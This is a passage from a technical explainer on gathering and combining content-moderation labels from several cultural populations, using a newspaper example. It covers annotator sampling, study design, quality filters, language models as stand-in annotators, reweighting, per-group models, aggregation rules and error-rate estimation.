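Online platforms mostly reach educated people with a good internet connection. Over half of the South African annotators had a degree, a far higher share than among South African adults overall. The people who know most about a harm may be the hardest to reach this way. A woman whose brothers check her phone is unlikely to label comments for pay, so the company might have to recruit through shelters or local women's organisations.

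### How many annotators to recruit from each population

In the pool from the earlier example, 10% of the annotators belong to B, the population that recognises the threats. The probability that five annotators drawn at random include nobody from B is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The company would have to draw 61 annotators per comment to have a 95% chance of getting at least three from B. Recruiting separately in B takes only three. If each of them calls the remark about the brothers harmful with probability 0.8, the probability that at least two do so is

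3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

Five annotators from B would raise this to 94%.

Now suppose the company recruits three annotators from each of four populations, and people in the other three populations call the remark harmful with probability 0.1. The benefit depends on how the company combines the twelve labels. The last column gives the chance of flagging a harmless comment that 10% of people in every population object to:

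| Labels per comment | Rule for flagging | Remark about the brothers | Harmless comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, drawn at random | Majority of all five | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 12, three per population | Majority of all twelve | 0.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 12, three per population | Majority within any one population | 90% | 11% |

Pooling the twelve labels is even less likely to catch the threat than using the original five, because seven people have to object and only three of the twelve come from B. Voting within each population catches the threat but flags about twelve times as many harmless comments as the original panel. Taking the same number of labels from each population also gives small populations extra influence, which the company can adjust by weighting the labels afterwards.

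Lee and colleagues paid £0.90 for a batch of 15 posts, or 6p per label. At that rate, labelling 10,000 comments costs £3,000 with five labels each and £7,200 with twelve, before platform fees and rejected work. With only £3,000, the company could get twelve labels each for about 4,200 comments.

Three annotators are too few to represent disagreement within B. If only 40% of people in B recognise a threat, a majority of a three-person panel will call it harmful 35% of the time. Such splits can occur even in a community that shares an experience of abuse. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for example, examines how attitudes differ within communities towards reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use.

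### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every population labels the same items, while in a nested design each population labels a different set of items. PRISM is an extreme case of nesting, because each participant rated their own conversation with a chatbot and nobody else rated it.

Let *s* be the average severity of the comments a population receives, and let *a* and *b* be the strictness of A and B. The difference between their average ratings is

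average from B − average from A = (*b* − *a*) + (*s*_B − *s*_A)

In a crossed design, both populations see the same comments, so the severity terms cancel and the difference in strictness remains. In a nested design, two very different situations can produce the same averages:

| Situation | Nested: average from A | Nested: average from B | Crossed: B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is one point stricter, and the comments are equally severe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
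| B is equally strict but gets comments that are one point more severe | 1 | 2 | 0 |

More nested labels would make both averages more precise but would not show which situation is real. A crossed design is also the only way to find comments that only one population considers harmful, because every population has to label the same comment.

A cheaper compromise is to give each population its own comments plus a few hundred that every population labels. The labels on the shared comments show which population is stricter on average, but they can show that a population overlooks a particular kind of harm only if the shared comments include examples of it.

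Crossing leads people to label posts they don't understand. Lee and colleagues allowed the answer "I don't know". On South African posts, Australians chose it 14% of the time and South Africans 4%. Americans chose it only 3% of the time, although these posts were just as foreign to them. The Americans were highly experienced Mechanical Turk workers, and Lee and colleagues suspect that such workers avoid the option, so some of the Americans' labels may be guesses.

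### Gathering items from more than one culture

If all the comments come from A's newspapers, annotators from B may never see a veiled family threat, and the company will conclude that the two populations largely agree.

To find posts that an American collection would omit, Lee and colleagues searched Reddit forums and the comments under news videos from four countries, using at least 20 locally supplied keywords for each country. Two local annotators screened 300 comments per country. The final set of 150 had equal numbers of comments that neither, one or both annotators had called hate, so it includes many borderline cases but can't be used to estimate how common hate is.

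A keyword search also misses hostility that uses no hostile word, such as "Her brothers will know what to do." The prompts that Tasawong and colleagues collected from native speakers avoid this limitation, because the speakers wrote them from scratch and chose the 1,338 local topics themselves. However, invented prompts may differ from what users type.

Selection can also happen later. Tasawong and colleagues kept only the taboo prompts that the language model had not refused, because they also wanted replies to label. This removed taboos that the model already handled well, so filters based on similar models may score worse on the remaining prompts than they would on local taboos in general.

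### Instructions, translation and harm categories

All annotators should answer the same question. CREHate told annotators to label posts from their own cultural perspective and also to consider how people of their nationality would see them. An annotator who disagrees with most compatriots can't give one label that reflects both views. The image study described earlier found that people expect others to perceive more harm than they do, so groups that resolve this conflict differently could appear to differ in strictness.

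Translation can be similarly misleading. Tasawong and colleagues had bilingual annotators correct machine translations of English prompts. Because the annotators started from the same draft, their versions were almost identical. They could also make a prompt ruder if that sounded more natural. This suits a test of safety filters, but in a comparison of populations, a ruder translation would make the population labeling it look stricter than it is. The company could check for this by asking bilingual annotators to label both the original and the translated prompts.

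Longer definitions do not always improve labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers studying television violence focused so much on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators agreed on their labels, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, practice rounds and a small pilot study in which researchers examine each disagreement to see whether unclear instructions caused it.

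Developers often give annotators a fixed list of harms. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) write in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that general lists tend to cover the same seven areas, such as misinformation, malicious use and discrimination. They argue that translating such a list is not enough and that the affected community should rework it. In education, their example, pupils need to be able to make mistakes safely in front of others, while teachers may supervise them more closely than adults elsewhere would accept. Annotators using a privacy category written for the general public could misjudge both situations. The argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether reworked categories produce better labels.

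Even careful local collection can rely on categories from another culture. When Lee and colleagues asked local people to name targets of hatred, they limited the question to race or ethnicity, gender or sexuality, and religion or culture, the three main categories of the older, mostly North American dataset. People despised for their class or accent would not fit easily into these categories. The newspaper company could ask people in each population to list harms before it chooses the categories, and include an "other harm" option with space for an explanation.

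### Quality checks that remove dissent

Some annotators will click at random or without reading. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) separates these spammers from people who make occasional mistakes and from people who interpret a text differently. All three groups agree less with the majority, but the company wants to keep the different interpretations.

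Suppose the majority calls 60 of 1,000 comments harmful. A spammer who always clicks "harmless" agrees with the majority on 94%. A careful annotator from B, who gives the majority's answer except on 80 veiled threats, agrees on 92%. Requiring at least 93% agreement would keep the spammer and dismiss the annotator from B.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified spammers. These were 19 of the 123 annotators in DICES-350 and 40 of the 207 in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. The first filter uses each annotator's average agreement with the others. The second, a statistical model called MACE, estimates how often each person gives the correct answer. The third, CrowdTruth, identifies workers who are "in constant disagreement" with others (*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing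 Ground Truth*, 2018).

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer, but agreement filters work best against random clicking. Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators with two of the filters helped slightly in DICES-350. In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. Removing more than about 5% generally pushed the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators.

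Control questions can also accidentally test annotators' opinions. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotation, gives an example in which every batch of 40 questions contained five checks. One specified the answer to give, two were repeated questions, and two were tweets that the researchers had labelled in advance as inoffensive or highly offensive. The researchers discarded any batch with two or more wrong answers, which removed 12% of the data. An attentive, consistent annotator who disagreed with them about both tweets would have had the batch discarded.

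Lee and colleagues took their hidden controls from posts that annotators in all five countries had labelled the same way. This prevents one country's usual view from counting as carelessness, though it doesn't protect someone whose view is rare everywhere. They also limited each annotator to 5% of the labels. Control questions unrelated to harm, such as "What is the third word on this page?", can't penalise anyone for their opinions. But *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that workers easily recognise such questions and can pass them while doing the real task badly.

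A developer can also look for problems that affect a whole population. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests and written reasons for choices to check both individual annotators and groups of 500 who shared a country and language. It removed more than 350 people who failed repeatedly. If many people in one group fail the same question, a bad translation is a more likely cause than carelessness.

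### Recording who labelled what

To compare populations later, the company has to keep every individual label, along with the annotator's code and population, the language version and the source of the comment. NLPositionality identified only browser sessions, so one person could appear as several annotators.

It should also keep the labels it rejects. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their test and found only two that still had usable data on known spammers. Without the rejected labels, nobody can check whether a filter removed most of the people from B.

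Datasets differ in how much they record about annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys such datasets and lists an Indonesian one, IndoToxic2024, that records annotators' religion, disability and presidential vote. Detailed records make it easier to explain disagreements but also easier to identify annotators, which could endanger someone from B who flags threats by relatives.

### Language models as substitute annotators

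Recruiting in four populations is slow, so a developer may ask a language model to answer on B's behalf. High overall agreement with people is weak evidence that this works. In *PersonaHate* (2026), labels from six automated judges matched the majority of three human annotators on 87% of 400 texts. They matched on 276 of the 281 texts where the humans were unanimous, which leaves about 72 matches among the other 119, or 61%. The judges therefore did only somewhat better than a coin toss on the texts that divide people, where a substitute's accuracy matters most.

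Saakyan and colleagues tested substitutes for whole cultural quadrants. Using 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3, they asked four models to predict whether most people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on part of the data and gave Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano only instructions. The comparison was a rule that always answers "unsafe". If a share *p* of the items is unsafe, that rule scores

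F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

which is already 0.75 when *p* is 0.6. The models beat the rule on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three with labels from all four quadrants. They did no better than the rule for the two quadrants with the fewest annotators across the eight datasets, secular-survival and traditional-self-expression. All four models were small, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the result may not hold for the best current models.

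Telling a model which population to represent often does little to improve its accuracy. When Lee and colleagues added "in Singapore" to their question, GPT-4's accuracy on Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

A description of the annotator can even make a model less accurate. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared the full spread of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. For one comment about abortion laws, four men all chose the second or third step of a five-point scale. Two women chose the lowest step, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average. The measure of similarity is

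*s* = 1 − ¼ × (|*P₁* − *Q₁*| + |*P₂* − *Q₂*| + |*P₃* − *Q₃*| + |*P₄* − *Q₄*|)

where *Pₖ* and *Qₖ* are the shares of each group's ratings at or below step *k*. Identical spreads score 1, and the men and women here score 0.75.

Without a profile, most models came closest to White annotators and to those with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues then told the models to answer as a member of a group. For offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings of models trained to follow instructions changed as follows:

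| Group | Group's real difference from the average annotator | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators and produced one for women that did not exist. Higher ratings generally moved these models further from human ratings, so similarity to Black annotators fell by 0.074 even though the change was in the right direction. These are groups of English-language annotators rather than national cultures, about which models may have even less information.

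Adding more detail to the profile doesn't solve this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes with five models. Agreement with human toxicity ratings usually peaked at one to three attributes. Mistral's kappa, for example, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included sexual orientation and political affiliation. But eight attributes allow 255 combinations, and the best of so many will often look good by luck. For offensiveness, with 31 combinations, three of the five models did best with no profile.

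Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, report a more favourable result. They asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, rather than to play an individual, and compared the estimates with labels from at least 50 American members of that group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

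This is possible because the average of a few labels is noisy. If a share *p* of the group objects, the average of *k* labels has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. With *p* = 0.8, the error for four labels is 0.04, the same as for a model that always outputs 0.6. Asking 50 people reduces the error to 0.003, but querying the model 50 times leaves it at 0.04. If the model misses the same harms as A and outputs 0.1, its error is 0.49, about three times that of a single label from B.

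Success with women's ratings is also weak evidence that a model can predict the ratings of smaller or more distinctive groups. Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no average difference between women and other annotators, so a model could do well by estimating what people in general think. Amin and colleagues found that errors grew as groups became more specific and tended to grow as they became less common. People also beat most models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. A model's estimates could supplement a few labels from B, but the company would need many real labels from B to know whether to trust those estimates.

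### Using models to choose items for human labelling

A model may still help to decide which comments should get twelve labels. Saakyan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to distinguish D3 comments that exactly one quadrant considered unsafe from comments that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. The two groups were the same size, so assigning every comment to the first group would have scored 0.67. Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.044).

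A modest classifier can still save money. Suppose it catches 75% of sensitive comments and wrongly selects a third of the safe ones, which gives an F1 of 0.72 on a balanced test. If 100 out of 1,000 comments are sensitive, it would select 375 comments, including 75 sensitive ones. A random selection of 375 would include about 38. If the selected comments get twelve labels each and the others get five, the average is 7.6 labels per comment, compared with 12 if every comment got twelve.

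The classifier makes this saving but misses 25 sensitive comments, which may not be a random quarter of the sensitive ones. It learns from disagreements among earlier annotators, so it can easily miss a kind of harm that was absent from its training data. The company should therefore also send a random sample of the unselected comments to all four populations. Training the classifier also requires human labels, and Saakyan and colleagues caution that this limits its use on new datasets.

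## Reweighting the labels or predicting each population separately

The newspaper company now has labels from four populations and needs one decision per comment. Some methods assume that every comment has a single true label and try to infer it. If the company knows whose views it wants to reflect, it can instead reach a decision without treating any population as wrong. It can reweight the labels to match its target population, or train a model to predict each population's judgement and then combine the predictions.

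### Post-stratification

When too few young people answer a poll, survey researchers count each young person's answers more heavily. This correction is called post-stratification. The weight for stratum *s*, such as an age group or a country, is

*wₛ* = *Pₛ* / *Sₛ*

where *Pₛ* is the stratum's share of the target population and *Sₛ* is its share of the annotators.

If the company's readers are half A and half B, but its original pool of annotators is 90% A and 10% B, labels from B get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and labels from A get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The average label for the remark about the brothers rises from 0.17 to 0.45, which is halfway between A's view (0.10) and B's (0.80) but still below the company's removal threshold of 0.7.

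*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies such weights by copying labels. In its example, six lenient and three strict annotators label each item, but the two types are equally common in the population. The weights are 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for the lenient type and 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 for the strict type. Only the ratio matters, so PAIR multiplies both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Every label from a strict annotator then appears twice in the training data, and the training program needs no changes.

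### A test with simulated annotators

Eckman and colleagues started from 3,000 English tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet they took 12 labels and calculated *p*, the share of annotators who objected. They then simulated lenient annotators, who object with probability *p* − *β*, and strict ones, who object with probability *p* + *β*, keeping both between 0 and 1. The gap *β* ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. They trained the language model RoBERTa on four versions of the data:

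| Training data | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Expected average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | *p* |
| Unbalanced, nine labels | 6 | 3 | *p* − *β*/3 |
| Unbalanced, twelve labels | 9 | 3 | *p* − *β*/2 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | *p* |

The averages in the last column hold unless a probability reaches 0 or 1.

For offensive language, PAIR fixed the calibration. With unbalanced training data, the gap between the model's scores and *p* grew with *β*, but after the correction it stayed about as small as with representative data. F1 hardly differed between the four versions. This is to be expected, because even at *β* = 0.30 the unbalanced pools lower the average label by only 0.10 or 0.15, which changes a yes-or-no answer only for tweets that slightly more than half of people find offensive. The correction matters more to a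 company that uses the scores themselves, for example to send borderline comments to a moderator.

There was no clear gain for hate speech, which made up about 17% of the labels. When *β* was between 0.10 and 0.20, the model trained on representative data even had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues suspect that this came from a combination of rare labels and the design of their simulation. Suppose nobody called a tweet hate speech, and *β* = 0.20. Lenient annotators still never object, because their rate can't fall below 0, while strict ones now object 20% of the time. The average label is 0.10 in the representative data and 0.05 in the more unbalanced data, so the unbalanced data come closer to the original *p* of 0. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reweighting helps with rare harms. PAIR showed signs of improving both calibration and F1 on 360 tweets where *p*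 was between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that avoids this problem.

### Limits of reweighting

Real annotators are more varied than two simulated types, and weights help only if the strata are related to the labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item in any of three datasets. If the company balanced its annotators by age and gender, it could still have too few who know what the remark about the brothers can mean. It also needs reliable population figures for each stratum and annotators who describe themselves accurately.

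Copying labels adds no information. Suppose 90 people from A and 10 from B label the remark. To give the populations equal influence, the company counts each label from B nine times. The 10 labels now carry as much weight as 90, but they still come from 10 people, and one careless click counts nine times. Survey statisticians describe the loss of precision with an effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 180² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 9²) = 36

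The 100 weighted labels are about as precise as 36 unweighted ones.

If nobody from B labelled anything, *S* is zero and the weight is undefined. A similar problem can occur within a stratum. If the only people from B on the platform are young men who have never heard of such attacks, weighting them up gives more influence to labels made without that knowledge.

### One output per annotator or group

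Reweighting still produces a single score, which hides who objected.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept annotators apart by giving a model one output for each of them. The outputs share the layers that process the text, so every label helps to train those layers, while each annotator's own final layer learns only from that person's labels. They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. To compare the model with one trained on majority votes, they took a majority vote over its 18 outputs:

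| Model | Hateful posts found | Flagged posts that were hateful | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 68.8% | 49.5% | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model per annotator | 46.1% | 64.0% | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 60.0% | 59.0% | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model had a higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more hateful posts than the model trained on majority votes. A post counted as hateful here if most annotators labelled it that way, so the comparison can't show whether the shared model is better at catching harms that only a minority recognises.

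The separate outputs are more useful for finding doubtful cases. If a share *q* of the outputs label a post "hateful", their variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the majority of outputs was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. A company could leave clear cases to the model and send posts with a high variance to moderators, though this would still miss any harm that all 18 annotators overlook.

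Each output needs many labels. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, the shared model beat the majority-vote model for only two of six emotions. Without the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better for four, though the ranges of the scores still overlapped. Outputs for thousands of crowd workers would also take a lot of computation to train. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per group, which outperformed both majority voting and individual outputs. However, an annotator who recognises veiled family threats but otherwise labels like everyone in A could end up in A's group, where the others would outvote them.

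The company could also define the groups itself. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, did this for DICES-990 and DIVE, with groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Their model adds what it has learned about an annotator's groups to its representation of the text. Training also penalises the model when its predictions for a group don't match how often that group said "unsafe". The scores below measure how well each method ranks individual labels by severity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

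| Method | DICES-990 | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| One output per annotator, averaged | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| One output per group | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Description of the group added to the text | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Parappan and Henao's model | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The methods in the top two rows give everyone the same prediction for an item, so they can't match every annotator when annotators disagree. The model with the best scores was also well calibrated to each group's labels, including any mistakes in them. A well-calibrated output for A would still be about 0.10 for the remark about the brothers.

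### Juries of simulated annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers decide whose judgements count. A developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six people from A and six from B. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 randomly drawn juries and uses the median result, so one unusual jury has little effect.

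The model predicts ratings much as a film recommender does, by combining what it has learned about the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding group membership reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from people's own past ratings. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the error for everyone else.

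They then asked content moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data, and changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The comments whose decisions changed were more divisive than the rest. These results don't show that the new decisions were better. Some of the changes may also come from the different model, because the juries were compared with the standard classifier and not with a jury that had the original mix of annotators.

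A jury can outvote a minority just as a pool can. If 80% of jurors from B and 10% of those from A call the remark about the brothers harmful, most juries reach a majority for "harmful" only when B has at least eight of the twelve seats. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury with the topic, for example by giving six seats to women when a tweet contains "#metoo", but no such keyword would pick out the remark about the brothers.

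### Predicting the spread of labels

A model can also learn from descriptions of annotators instead of their identities, which lets it make predictions for people who never labelled anything. In *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, Parappan and Henao (2025) first use a language model to list values that might lead people to call a text safe or unsafe. A second model combines these values with an annotator's age, gender, country and other characteristics, and outputs the probability that such a person would call the text unsafe. Running it for everyone in a target population gives a distribution of predicted judgements, which can be used to calculate the majority view in each group.

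The model gives everyone with the same profile the same prediction, so it can't represent disagreement between two women of the same age and background. It also doesn't separate values from knowledge. One conversation in DICES contains an ethnic slur that American and Indian annotators judged differently, and Parappan and Henao suggest that some annotators knew the word better than others. A model that predicts both groups accurately will reproduce the judgement of people who don't know what the slur means.

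### What information about annotators adds

Giving a model an annotator's demographic profile helps it predict the judgments of groups more than those of individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked nine language models to predict offensiveness labels with and without this profile. Adding the profile raised accuracy on individual labels only from 58.7% to 58.8%, but it reduced the squared error from 0.191 to 0.128 when predictions for each item were averaged across annotators. Averaging cancels much of the individual variation and leaves the differences between groups.

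Some of this gain may come just from making the model's answers more varied. Without a profile, a model tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average for an item will often be close to 0 or 1. Profiles make the answers vary, which can bring the average closer to the annotators' actual average even if the model is wrong about which annotators said yes.

A person's own ratings are more informative than their demographics. In the American dataset *PluriHarms*, 100 annotators each rated the same 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. The prompts were mostly borderline cases, chosen after a language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Annotators' traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved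 harm to children, explained 27%.

The developers then tested how well models could predict ratings of 50 prompts, given information about the other 100. On the 100-point scale, GPT-4.1 made these average errors:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 points |
| Everyone's average ratings of the other 100 prompts | 25.4 points |
| A summary of one person's values, based on their ratings | 23.3 points |
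| That person's own ratings of the other 100 prompts | 19.6 points |

Personalisation therefore reduced the error by about a quarter, while average ratings barely helped. GPT-5 did about as well, with an error of 19.5 points. Part of the gain may come from learning whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, rather than which harms they recognise. The result also doesn't show how well a model can learn another culture's judgements. In addition, a news site can't ask each reader to rate 100 prompts first.

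### Combining the populations' judgements

Once the company can predict what share of each population would object to a comment, it still has to decide what to do with it. It could remove a comment when the weighted average passes 50%, when most people object in at least three of the four populations, or when most people object in any one of them. These rules can disagree, as some invented comments show:

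| Comment | A | B | C | D | Average over 50% | Majority in three populations | Majority in any population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open death threat | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| A joke about a recent massacre | 95% | 95% | 40% | 40% | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| A crude insult to a politician | 55% | 60% | 55% | 10% | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| The remark about the brothers | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | Keep | Keep | Remove |
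| A gay couple's wedding announcement | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10% | Keep | Keep | Remove |

The average, here with equal weights, reflects how many people in each population object. The company can also give more weight to larger populations or to those most at risk. Counting populations stops large ones from outweighing small ones, but it treats a population where 55% object the same as one where 95% do. Only the "any population" rule flags a harm that just one population recognises.

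That rule also adds up everyone's false alarms. Suppose each population wrongly objects to 5% of harmless comments, and these mistakes are independent. The probability that at least one of four populations objects is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

or 18.5%. Among 9,800 harmless comments, the company would remove about 1,820, compared with 490 if it used one population. With ten populations the rate would be 40%. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all four populations objected to the same harmless comments, the combined rate would stay at 5%, and if their mistakes never overlapped it would be 20%.

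Requiring a second population to agree removes most of the false alarms but also most of the benefit. Suppose B's judgement catches 90% of veiled family threats and each of the others catches 5%:

| Populations that must object | Harmless comments removed | Veiled family threats removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18.5% | 91% |
| At least two | 1.4% | 13% |
| At least three | 0.05% | 0.7% |

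The company could instead make each population's test stricter. A false-alarm rate of about 1.3% per population brings the combined rate back to 5%, though each test would then miss more harms. Or it could use the "any population" rule only to choose comments for human review, so that a false alarm takes up a moderator's time instead of silencing a reader.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that a global platform could keep one shared model and adjust its decisions to local values, using B's judgement on B's pages. This works badly for people who live among a different majority, such as a woman from B whose brothers threaten her on A's pages.

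### When labels carry prejudice

The main ethical objection to giving every population a say is that a population's labels can reflect prejudice as well as insight. Most people in C may object to the wedding announcement because they disapprove of gay couples. They may also call any criticism of their religion harmful. Under the "any population" rule, C's majority could silence gay people and religious critics everywhere. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this problem, writing that "the resulting model will be racist" if a developer selects racist jurors.

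The company can't solve this by finding a better formula for the shares. In the table above, the remark about the brothers and the wedding announcement have the same four percentages in a different order, so any rule that treats the populations alike will remove both or keep both.

Prejudice can also make people overlook harm. The "any population" rule protects best against this, although it is also the most exposed to prejudiced objections. If C regards abuse of gay people as harmless, the other three populations can overrule C. If three of the four share the prejudice, the rule still protects gay people as long as the fourth objects to the abuse, whereas under a majority rule the abuse would stay up.

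Gordon and colleagues reply that some people's prejudices already determine the results of ordinary training, but it isn't clear whose. They defend juries as a form of procedural justice, which is about getting the process right and doesn't guarantee fair results. They want developers to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders test different ones, so that people affected by the decisions can challenge who was included or left out. Publishing the make-up would help a gay reader see why the site removed the wedding announcement, but wouldn't restore it.

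Another reply is to give more influence to the people a comment targets. Ten of the 16 moderators said they had done this, and one reduced the influence of groups that might harm minorities. For the wedding announcement, gay annotators, including those from C, would get more seats. This approach is harder to apply to religious criticism, because believers may see themselves as the target, while people who have left the religion may see the believers' complaints as the threat.

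The company could also set limits that no population can override. Its policy might state that mentioning a gay relationship or criticising a doctrine is never harmful in itself. In Coyne's terms, annotators would then extend the company's judgement on those subjects and have authority only on other subjects. This protects the couple, but the limits then depend on the company's own blind spots.

Excluding C altogether would be a mistake, because annotators who are prejudiced about some things may recognise harms that others miss. Suppose someone posts a neighbour's name and street and writes that he has insulted the prophet. In a place where such accusations have led to mob violence, C's annotators may recognise the danger in a post that everyone else mistakes for religious debate. C also includes gay people and religious critics, whose views are lost if the company treats everyone in C as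 sharing one view. Oesterling and colleagues warn that we can't infer what a particular member values from differences between groups, and Parappan and Henao warn that grouping people by culture can reinforce stereotypes.

Asking annotators who would be hurt, and how, can separate some of these cases. An annotator who expects a mob to attack the neighbour has made a prediction that the company can compare with police or news reports, while one who objects to the wedding announcement because it is sinful has made no such prediction. But another annotator may say that the announcement will harm children. The company would then need evidence about children, which it cannot get by reweighting the labels.

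## Estimating error rates when the true labels are unknown

Reweighting and group predictions leave each population's judgements as they are. Suppose the newspaper company instead wants to know whether a comment actually puts somebody in danger. Each comment then has a true label, and each population has error rates. The company has no gold labels for measuring these rates, but under strong assumptions it can estimate them from the annotators' agreements and disagreements alone.

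### How disagreement reveals error rates

In the simplest case, three annotators label the same comments. Each is right with a fixed probability *p*, whether or not the comment is harmful, and they make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

which rearranges to

2 × P(agree) − 1 = (2*p₁* − 1)(2*p₂* − 1)

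Write *c* for 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who flips a coin. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comments, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then

*c₁c₂* = 0.48, *c₁c₃* = 0.32, *c₂c₃* = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last gives *c₁*² = 0.64. So *c₁* is 0.8, and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 70% of the time.

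Two annotators would not be enough to estimate each one's error rate. If they agree on 74% of items, one could be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, or one could always be right and the other right 74% of the time.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on medical records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the patient's true one. Applied to harm labels, their model replaces the single accuracy *p* with a sensitivity *sⱼ* and a false-positive rate *fⱼ* for each annotator *j*. It rests on four assumptions:

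| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| One truth | Each comment is either harmful or harmless, whoever labels it | The joke about the flag may hurt readers in one country only |
| Class-conditional error | An annotator's error rates depend only on the true label | An annotator catches insults but misses veiled threats |
| Conditional independence | Once we know the true label, one annotator's label tells us nothing about another's | People from one place overlook the same comments |
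| One prevalence | Every comment has the same prior probability *π* of being harmful, independently of the others | Abuse comes in bursts under the same story |

Independence lets us multiply the annotators' probabilities. For comment *i*, let

*aᵢ* = the product of *sⱼ* for everyone who flagged it and 1 − *sⱼ* for everyone who did not

*bᵢ* = the product of *fⱼ* for everyone who flagged it and 1 − *fⱼ* for everyone who did not

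These are the probabilities of the labels if the comment is harmful and if it is harmless. Since we don't know which it is, we average over both possibilities:

P(labels for comment *i*) = *π* *aᵢ* + (1 − *π*) *bᵢ*

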